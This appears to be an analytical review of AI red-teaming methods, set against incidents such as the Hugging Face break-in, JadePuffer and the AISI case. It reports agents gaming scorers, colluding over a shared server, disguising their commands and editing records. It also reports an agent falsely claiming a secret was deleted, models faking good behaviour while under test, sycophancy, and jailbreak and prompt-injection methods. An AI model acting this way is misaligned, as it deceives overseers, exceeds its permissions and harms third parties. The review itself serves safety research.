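Vaid knew in advance what kind of misconduct he was looking for, but Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) left this open in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up six agents with the OpenClaw software and gave them email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks looking for anything that would go wrong. The paper presents eleven case studies.

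In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. With the researcher's approval, it wiped its own email setup instead and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the software, and the email was still on the provider's server. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the complete email containing it when someone asked for the email instead.

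The second case is mostly a misuse problem, since an outsider extracted private information. The first is harder to classify because, although the researcher pushed for the deletion, nobody asked for a false report or wanted the owner to lose access to email. The agent caused the damage while trying to help a stranger, so a team that modeled its tests on a disloyal employee would have had little reason to try this scenario.

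Shapira and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate failure rates. They argue that one concrete counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability, whereas showing that a system is safe takes far more evidence. That argument is correct, and they also describe five attacks that failed, which many red teams leave out. But a developer choosing whether to fix the false reports or the leaked emails can't tell from the case studies which happens more often. People also initiated most of what the agents did, and scheduled tasks often failed to run, so the study is a weak test of what such agents would do if left alone for weeks.

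Automated exploration is cheaper and easier to repeat. The auditing agent that Bricken and colleagues describe found the planted behaviors and also natural ones in Claude 4, such as a tendency for long conversations to drift into what Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". But a program like Petri still starts with instructions that a person or another program has to think of, and even 700 of them can leave out the situation that would reveal misaligned behavior.

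In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. It has now added one, so its tests, like MITRE's catalogue, are partly based on incidents that have already happened.

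Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs of the new exercise. The figures for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. Anthropic cautions that these rates are probably too high, because the automated auditor tries to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in real use.

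### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test is over. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models considered doing this in its written reasoning. When a simulated employee ordered it to release another model without authorization, it noted that if this was a test, refusing would earn trust it could use for sabotage later, and it refused. The auditor could see the plan in its reasoning, but a model that kept such thoughts out of its reasoning would have seemed trustworthy.

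Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In every harmful run of the new security exercise, Mythos 5 wrote that the situation was in some way fake. In 76% of these runs it seemed to treat everything as simulated, and in the rest it thought the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. The exercise was a simulation, so its reasoning was correct. A model that harms only imaginary victims might also be harmless in practice.

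The real incident makes this excuse less convincing. While attacking real systems, Mythos 5 also wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic's researchers later reran the model from points in the record with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's stated belief that nothing is real may therefore be partly a justification for continuing with the task.

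The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to interpret. It raised the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not mention a test, but they concede that it may still have suspected one without writing that down.

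The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on records of real work at Anthropic, partly to see whether the auditing program could produce situations realistic enough to trigger the sabotage, and it did. Testers can also replay real conversations or agent sessions, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, which leaves far fewer artificial details for a model to notice. But a replay often covers only the model's next step, and Anthropic warns that one step taken from another model's work may poorly predict how a model would behave over a long task of its own.

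## What recorded attacks and agent failures show

Real events are a useful check on both approaches because a simulated scenario can contain only what its designer thought of. Records of misuse can show whether a team that copied earlier attackers would have been ready for later ones. Records of misaligned behavior can show whether anyone had described a failure before it happened, and what kind of test might have revealed it.

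### What malicious users do with AI

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on people caught misusing the companies' models. It finds that attackers mostly use language models to speed up their work and rarely to attack in new ways. They use the models to gather information about targets, write and debug malware, and compose phishing messages. Groups thought to work for governments also use them to run influence campaigns, including one with about 100 fake social media accounts.

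Anthropic reported a more autonomous operation in November 2025. A group that it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. The operators got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company testing defenses. They used mostly standard tools. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, so people still had to check its results.

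JadePuffer, an attack in July 2026, seemed to need people even less. The security company Sysdig considers it the first ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish (Paganini, *JADEPUFFER*, 2026). Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment. The AI agent broke into a server, collected passwords, moved to a second system, encrypted a database and destroyed data. The agent got in through a vulnerability in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications (Mishcon de Reya, *JADEPUFFER*, 2026). The vulnerability had been in a public catalogue since 2025.

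According to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026), people chose the target and set up the infrastructure, so Happe and colleagues go too far when they say that a language model performed the entire operation. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that an analyst at the security company Expel thought the operator looked unskilled. The operator had kept no decryption keys and had no bitcoin address for collecting a ransom.

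Those mistakes matter for how a red team scores attacks. A team emulating a ransomware gang might count an attack as successful only if the gang could collect its money. JadePuffer would fail that test, but without the keys its operator could not have restored the data even if the victim paid. An emulation exercise should therefore record damage to the victim separately from whether the attacker got what they wanted.

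Campus Technology reports 894 ransomware-victim listings in July 2026, 22% more than in June and the highest monthly total of the year up to then. That count covers ransomware of every kind, so it does not show how much AI contributed. Scholes concludes that JadePuffer changes little for defenders because the fundamentals of security still matter.

### Predicting the next attack from the last one

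If a red team had written a new emulation plan after each of these reports, its mid-2025 plan would have featured a person asking a chatbot for help with phishing and malware. The plan could have included most of the techniques in the espionage campaign, because they were standard, but probably not an AI agent carrying them out with little supervision. OpenAI's June 2025 abuse report did contain a hint of this, mentioning that attackers were looking into AI-driven penetration testing.

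A plan based on the espionage report would have included the agent and come close to JadePuffer's methods. But it would have assigned those methods to a well-funded government group, whereas JadePuffer's operator seems to have been an amateur.

The reports covered techniques well but were a poor guide to who could use them. In the retailer's profile of a fraud group, the entries on skill, money and time would have gone out of date first. A team can partly correct for this by keeping the documented techniques and giving the emulated attacker a current AI agent and many more attempts. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly proposed combining a known group's methods with evidence about what AI makes easier.

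False pretexts and divided tasks are common jailbreaking methods, so open-ended probing for jailbreaks could have shown that the safeguards were weak against both, though it would not have revealed that a government group was about to use these methods against 30 organizations.

The record may also make attackers look less inventive than they are. Defenders recognize familiar methods more easily, so an attack that uses a new method is less likely to appear in a report.

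### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious documented failure without an outside attacker happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

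Many of the tasks were probably impossible, because the specified vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI, 198 of the tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened from about 1,300 agents' records and more than 70,000 messages and files:

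1. On July 8, agents looking for a way around their tasks noticed that they shared a server that supplied software packages. They could create folders on it, and they began using the folder names as messages. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests eventually took part.
2. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained this way, so they did not simply submit it.
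3. They set out to fool the scorer instead. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, alter the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the rest useful information.
4. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal files, and then ran their own commands on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack.
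5. Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the others on July 13.

By then, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Testing one agent at a time could not have shown this cooperation. Estimates that treat each run as independent would not have accounted for how quickly one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

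OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, which fits better because they could already calculate the flags. A team that expected agents to steal answers might guard the answer key and pay little attention to the scorer or the agents' records. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had run one command while making it look as though it had run another. The cases METR found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

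METR's account has some weaknesses. OpenAI set the period METR could investigate and could remove confidential material, although METR says its report notes any important removals. The records were also so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically.

### Warnings before the break-in

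OpenAI had seen parts of this before. In May, an agent that could not complete its task left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file, and such notes grew into a message board. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server to exchange messages. The staff on duty advised that the run did not need to stop.

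The agents' traffic crashed the server on July 4. OpenAI then discovered that someone had gained administrator access. It blocked the vulnerability and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents got out through a different vulnerability. In a later review, OpenAI also found that agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

OpenAI's records therefore contained nearly every element of the break-in before it began, although nobody had put them together. A red team with those records could have built a sealed copy of the network with an imitation of Hugging Face, given many agents impossible tasks, and watched what they did. This may be the closest thing to adversary emulation for misaligned behavior. The company's own agents would be the adversary, and the team would copy their past conduct.

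METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing (*Progress Report March*, 2026). As part of that work, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was "an evil Claude" and working out how to start such a deployment without getting caught.

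That exercise treated the model as the adversary, and its subject was close to what happened at OpenAI. But the exercise involved a hostile model trying to stay hidden, while at OpenAI hundreds of agents helped each other pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* five things she was wrong about when she started, including the number of agents, their motive and their willingness to risk their own tasks for the group. She already knew that an attack had taken place, so predicting such details in advance would have been even harder.

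### Agents that targeted real people at AISI

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face locked the agents out, AISI had a similar failure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which seven models with access to the real internet attacked simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

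In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI says it did not anticipate behavior this extensive or severe.

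Faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

AISI and OpenAI were both testing how a human attacker could misuse these models. They gave the agents a goal and let them choose the method, which allowed misaligned behavior to appear. A scripted emulation of a known intrusion would probably have given the agents fewer chances to do anything unexpected. Neither organization was watching closely enough to stop the behavior when it started. AISI now plans to limit internet access more tightly and to use monitoring that can block an agent during a test.

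These incidents are weak evidence of how often agents would do such things in ordinary use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of up to 100 or more when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The failure involved no hacking or unusual permissions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

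In an account published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had scored well on standard tests and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had informally talked with the model said its behavior felt slightly off, but they had not specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update because of the favorable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

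OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes had together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

The trial with real users was close to operational testing, which should be good at finding common failures. It missed this one because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The informal testers noticed that the model felt off, but an impression like that is hard to weigh against good results. A follow-up test that counted how often the model endorsed bad ideas would have given OpenAI a figure to compare with those results.

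### Which tests could have shown these failures

The verdicts in the last two columns are judgments made in hindsight, and they do not come from the organizations that investigated the events.

| Event | Main cause | Did an earlier threat model describe it? | Test that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Attackers handed most of a standard intrusion to an AI agent | The techniques, yes; the agent's large share of the work, only as a hint | Emulation with an AI agent doing the hacking, plus a jailbreak hunt |
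| JadePuffer, 2026 | An apparently unskilled operator used a capable agent and a known vulnerability | Mostly, but for a more skilled attacker | Emulation of an amateur with a current AI agent |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Persistent agents had impossible tasks and a shared server | The general danger, yes; the motive and scale, apparently not | Many agents with impossible tasks on a sealed network |
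| AISI incident, 2026 | Agents had hard or faulty tasks and open internet access | Only in general terms | Open-ended runs with imitation websites and people |
| Sycophantic update, 2025 | Training gave too much weight to users' approval | Yes, but no release test covered it | Informal conversations, followed by a test that measured flattery |

Emulation works best on the two misuse cases, if the team updates the attacker's resources. The other three cases needed tests that gave more freedom to either the agents or the people talking to the model. But these tests are easy to name only because the outcome is known. A team choosing tests in June 2026 would have had to pick the sealed network out of a long list of plausible scenarios.

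### What incident records leave out

The table is also an unrepresentative sample, because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not link its own agents to the break-in until July 20, after an alert about its internal systems. AISI discovered its incident because an agent set off a general security alarm by sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and it might have missed an agent that set off no alarm.

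*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. That figure shows how much the monitors missed, but it excludes incidents that people missed too.

Abuse reports are also incomplete, because a company can see only what happens on its own service. They miss anyone who runs an open model on a private computer. Happe and colleagues note that small open models have started to achieve competitive results in hacking. If attackers switch to them, the companies' reports will become a worse basis for emulation.

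A company that notices a failure still has to decide whether to disclose it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Some of the apparent surge in such incidents in summer 2026 may therefore be due to more disclosure. The commentary *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about the failures inside OpenAI only because its agents attacked another company. That is hard to prove, but OpenAI did publish its detailed account of the May and June warnings after the break-in. METR acknowledges that while drafting its report it considered whether criticism might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

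Those earlier warnings were near misses. Sidhu and colleagues say mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but they found no widely adopted system for doing so with AI. Definitions of an AI incident also differ. The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm, but the definition used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm and would probably exclude AISI's incident.

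Press attention also shapes the record, because public databases draw heavily on news stories. A fatal crash involving a self-driving car will make the news, but a company that loses customer records to a prompt injection may never disclose it. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the AI Incident Database at 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Krawczyk and colleagues also found that contributors often leave out optional labels, such as the attacker's intent. A red team can take scenarios from the database, but it shouldn't use the number of entries to estimate how common a type of failure is.

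### What companies ask outsiders to report

Some failures never enter the record because companies do not invite reports of them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the vulnerability-reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. It found that 36% had no public channel for reports and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Among the vendors that mentioned them, whether a report was accepted depended heavily on the type of problem.

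| Type of problem | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Google justified its exclusion by saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Other companies said they could not reproduce the behavior reliably or saw no effect on security. Google's point about the user's session makes sense when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude, but other users might harm people with the answers they get.

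Piao and colleagues then compared the policies with 260 research papers and with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the vendors. Vendors and researchers focused on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned harmful or misleading content. Vendors tended to address AI problems in their policies only after researchers had studied them and incidents had occurred.

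The mismatch arises partly because the sources draw on different information. Journalists can easily quote an offensive chatbot, but a stolen model leaves little public evidence. A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its main program may also accept them through a separate channel for safety problems, as some do. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its bounty for the safety risks of AI agents.

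Even so, these policies affect which cases later red teams can study. If a vendor won't accept reports of a jailbreak, an outside tester who finds one has less reason to document it carefully, and the vendor has less chance to learn whether criminals are using the same method. A team that builds an emulation plan from reported cases will find many examples of stolen data and few of people getting dangerous help from a chatbot.

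## What reviews, interviews and official rules say about practice

Better incident records would help only teams that plan their tests around an attacker, and published work suggests that few AI red teams do. The clearest evidence comes from a review by the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon University research center that works for the US Defense Department. The review covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming.

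*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI papers with the cybersecurity papers by the stages of an exercise that each paper mentions. None of the AI papers reported agreeing on terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system for ways in, analyzing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. All of them reported attacking an AI component, which none of the cybersecurity papers did.

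These zeros probably exaggerate the difference. A paper on a new jailbreak may leave out how the team agreed on its scope, and a chatbot behind a single text box gives testers little to scan. Some of the cybersecurity papers may describe systems that contained no AI. Sinha and several co-authors also wrote the review, and they use it to support their own proposal. But the gap would still matter for the retailer, because the fraud group could combine injected emails with a stolen password.

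*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, an earlier survey by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), found that companies' own exercises often had vague aims. It examined six, including Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's test of GPT-4 and a public event at DEF CON. Some had a specific aim, such as Anthropic's study of risks to national security, but broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behavior, were more common. Organizers hoped that a broad aim would lead testers to try many different things, but some testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers came easily. Broad aims did slightly better in the 2026 experiment on instructions, but it did not measure how varied the attempts were.

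In three of the six cases, the organizers published no examples of the harmful behavior they found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Their list of questions for organizers includes whether the testers' resources realistically match the adversary's. They found their cases through news stories and public reports, so they could not rule out that companies do more careful work in private.

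### What testers say about their work

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Twenty described red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged a search mainly by its success rate, how much of the space it covered and how varied its results were. The other two thought of red-teaming as detecting harmful text. Nineteen of the 22 focused on single exchanges with a model, although a longer conversation can hide what the user wants.

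Even open-ended probing has limits, which often come from material that testers reuse. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing collections and rarely questioned the definitions of harm that came with them. One participant had picked mostly questions about illegal acts, because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another found that a collection of more than 100 harmful actions was mostly rewordings. None of the 22 had worked on red-teaming with an expert from outside computer science, though one said that only a professional could judge whether an answer about making poison gas was accurate.

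The choice of participants explains some of this. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also excluded work on security exploits, where they would have been most likely to meet people who emulate attackers. Their study is good evidence of how academics produce prompts that other testers reuse, but it provides little evidence about red teams inside companies.

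For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China, including company red-teamers, engineers, a product manager and university researchers. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding could lead to expensive changes and a delay.

One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another tester's team fabricated weather disasters while attacking a forecasting product, and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied its data. Managers first thought the fake disasters might be useful for social media promotion, but later ordered the team to stop.

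Two participants worked from lists of banned words. Government agencies and companies that monitor public opinion had compiled one list of four to five thousand terms. Testers could use any prompt that might make the model produce a listed word, so this was a kind of search for jailbreaks. But the goal was so narrow that a harmful answer would pass if it avoided those words.

A manager told the tester who used this list to be imaginative and skip any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. This is the opposite of emulation, and the manager's assumption is doubtful, since JadePuffer's agent broke in through a vulnerability that had been public since 2025. Another company came closer to emulation by recruiting especially aggressive users and placing them among its professional testers as potential attackers.

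These are individual recollections, and more than half of the participants had been red-teaming for under a year. Many other countries have no exact equivalent of China's rules on banned content. But companies everywhere feel pressure to release products on time, and neither approach protects a team from a manager who wants it to find nothing.

### Microsoft's scheme for describing a threat

Microsoft has published a fuller account of one company's work. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw on more than 80 operations that the company's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The team describes each threat in five parts. For an assistant that summarizes email, they might be:

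- *System*: the email assistant
- *Actor*: a scammer
- *Tactics, techniques and procedures*: sending an email with hidden instructions to show the user a malicious link
- *Weakness*: the model's difficulty in telling instructions from the material it reads
- *Impact*: stolen data or malicious software on the user's computer, if the user clicks the link

The team matches techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can, but the actor does not have to be hostile. In two of the five cases Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, the actor is an ordinary user who means no harm.

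| System | Actor | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images | Hostile user | Placed forbidden requests in an image; the model often complied, although it usually refused them as text |
| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Assured the model that nobody would be harmed, then had it try to talk a person into a scam |
| Chatbot | User in distress | Held conversations in which the user expressed depressive thoughts or an intention of self-harm |
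| Image generator | Average user | Asked for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", 50 times per prompt, and recorded the genders |
| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Used a malicious video file to exploit an outdated software component |

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. They criticize most AI safety research for assuming an attacker and overlooking accidental failures.

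Including innocent users makes the scheme more useful for testing for misaligned behavior, but its terms are still those used for attacks. The entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic, although someone in distress is not trying to evade anything. The scheme also has no separate entry for the actor's skill, money or time. A team could fill in all five parts, with "scammer" as the actor, and still use expertise and equipment that few scammers have, in which case the test would not be an emulation.

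Several of the team's lessons support emulation. The team starts from harm that could happen in practice and works backward to the ways someone might cause it. It recommends trying simple attacks first, because real attackers seldom use the computationally intensive mathematical searches common in research. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of phishing pages that had fooled an automated detector. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

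The team also attacks whole systems. In one operation, it used prompt injections in a language with little training data to find the names of internal functions. It then used another injection to generate a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract private data. A test of the model alone would not have shown that these steps worked together.

Other lessons support open-ended probing. Standard safety tests measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined, so the team explores what new abilities might make possible. It ran the scam test out of concern that newer models might be more persuasive. The team also built PyRIT, a free program that automates attacks, including the PAIR loop, so that it can try many more attacks. The team still relies on people to decide which risks matter and to judge answers in fields such as medicine.

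Microsoft does not report how many failures each approach found, and five selected cases cannot show which found more. But the outdated video component was a serious weakness that a team would miss if it only wrote prompts.

### Whether AI red teams should work like cybersecurity teams

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt adversary emulation and explicit threat models. They argue that attackers look for the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. Red-teaming is also expensive, so teams have to concentrate on the weaknesses that real attackers are most likely to use. Sinha and colleagues criticize jailbreak researchers for pursuing small gains in success rates, sometimes without checking whether an attacker could find the same information with a web search.

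They recommend that a team write down its threat model in as much detail as possible and keep to it. It should build attacker profiles from threat intelligence and the company's own records, and update the profiles often. They also want AI teams to adopt rules of engagement, which are agreements with the system's owner on scope, limits, legal protection and the disclosure of results. Such an agreement might have helped the testers in China whose managers interfered during an exercise, but a manager could also use one to exclude awkward targets from the start.

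Sharing results matters because models from different companies can have the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from an OpenAI model and reported it. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

Opponents of applying cybersecurity's procedures to AI say it differs in kind from ordinary software. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy* calls traditional red-teaming inadequate for AI and says a broader range of techniques and skills is needed. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming* also describes the practice as fundamentally different from traditional security work. Some opponents want separate bug bounties and flaw-reporting centers for AI. They warn that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing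 quickly.

Many ordinary software vulnerabilities come from an isolated mistake, such as an unchecked input, and a small change can fix them. An AI model, however, may fail only in rare circumstances that nobody predicted, for reasons nobody can trace. A red team that uses only one attacker's methods may never create those circumstances.

Sinha and colleagues accept that AI fails in new ways, but deny that this justifies a separate discipline. Cybersecurity has already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices. Parts that are safe on their own can form an unsafe system, so testers need to understand both the model and the software. They recommend randomized tests and new methods for finding rare failures, and permit speculative threat models that have some basis in reality. Their proposal therefore allows more open-ended probing than its critics suggest.

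Their reply is convincing for prompt injection, where an outsider uses the model to reach other software, but weaker for misaligned behavior. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that treating the software itself as the adversary differs substantially from existing threat models, and suggest disloyal employees as a parallel. In 2025, they could also say that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. That was no longer true after the break-in at Hugging Face, which would have been hard to predict from a profile of a disloyal employee.

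The disagreement is partly about terminology. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* cites experts who think that attacking a model with prompts resembles software stress testing more than traditional red-teaming. People who accept that view could keep both activities and stop expecting one to substitute for the other. In Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Victoria Westerhoff of Microsoft's red team suggests that AI security could copy cybersecurity's shared language for describing risk.

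Any plan narrows the search somewhat. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* describes a bank that could test either the security of its building or whether its employees fall for deception. Lockpicks help with the first test but could make employees suspicious in the second. If the bank equips its team for the wrong test, a good result may give it false confidence. An AI team that receives only a chat window and a list of forbidden topics is similarly limited, even if it may write any prompt.

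In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) instead criticize companies for usually testing only what they have already built. They see red-teaming as critical thinking about a whole system, from first proposal to retirement, by legal, policy and subject experts as well as engineers. A team might first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. A team working for the retailer might later ask whether the support agent needs access to every customer's orders.

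Majumdar and colleagues agree with Sinha and colleagues that AI teams should learn from cybersecurity, and recommend ATT&CK to make routine tests more structured. But they think cybersecurity has turned red-teaming into a purely adversarial exercise. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI, because AI models behave probabilistically and their effects depend on the people and organizations around them.

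One objection to their approach is that a review of everything from training data to retirement could go on indefinitely, while Sinha and colleagues want teams to spend their limited time on the most dangerous weaknesses. Majumdar and colleagues answer that an organization can benefit from knowing about a risk before release even if it doesn't fix it. They offer no case in which such a review caught a failure that ordinary testing had missed. But the interviews in China support their argument for starting earlier, and reviewers might have challenged OpenAI's decision to let thousands of agents share one package server.

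### What rules and guides require

The rules for European banks come closest to pure emulation. Under TIBER-EU, a framework the European Central Bank introduced in 2018, specialists first study who might attack a particular bank and how. A red team then uses those attackers' methods against the bank's live systems, without warning the staff who defend them. The framework also allows a forward-looking scenario that goes beyond what known attackers have done. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required selected financial institutions to undergo such threat-led tests, normally at least every three years.

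This suits banks because criminals have attacked them for decades and left a long record. Developers of new AI models have far fewer past attacks to copy, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets different requirements. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to find unexpected behavior, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. The chapter covers loss of control over a model as well as misuse, so this commitment applies to misaligned behavior too.

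The code also requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might realistically misuse it. This is easy to confuse with emulation, which also limits testers to what the attacker would do. A team emulating the fraud group, for example, stops after 50 emails because the group would. Under the code, a company may use stronger methods than the likely attacker but not weaker ones. OpenAI's attempt to find the worst that a well-funded group could do with gpt-oss is closer to this requirement than MITRE's plan for emulating APT3 is.

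American guidance gives less detail about method. A 2023 presidential order defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, including "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". That definition fits open-ended probing, since it mentions adversarial methods but no particular adversary. Feffer and colleagues, who quote it, found it strikingly vague. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

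*AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the practice as a third-party safety and security evaluation. It treats red-teaming as one part of testing and evaluation, and urges evaluators to build on experience from software security instead of starting again. This supports Sinha and colleagues' general position, but CISA does not tell teams to imitate attackers. US guidance for ordinary information systems is more specific. Majumdar and colleagues quote a NIST security control under which red teams "simulate attempts by adversaries" to break into an organization's systems.

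OWASP, the software security nonprofit, published the newest of these guides, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, on October 20, 2026. It divides a test into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The first three resemble the stages missing from the AI papers in the Software Engineering Institute's review. The persistence phase comes from network intrusions and means little for a chatbot that retains nothing between conversations, but it matters for an agent with lasting memory.

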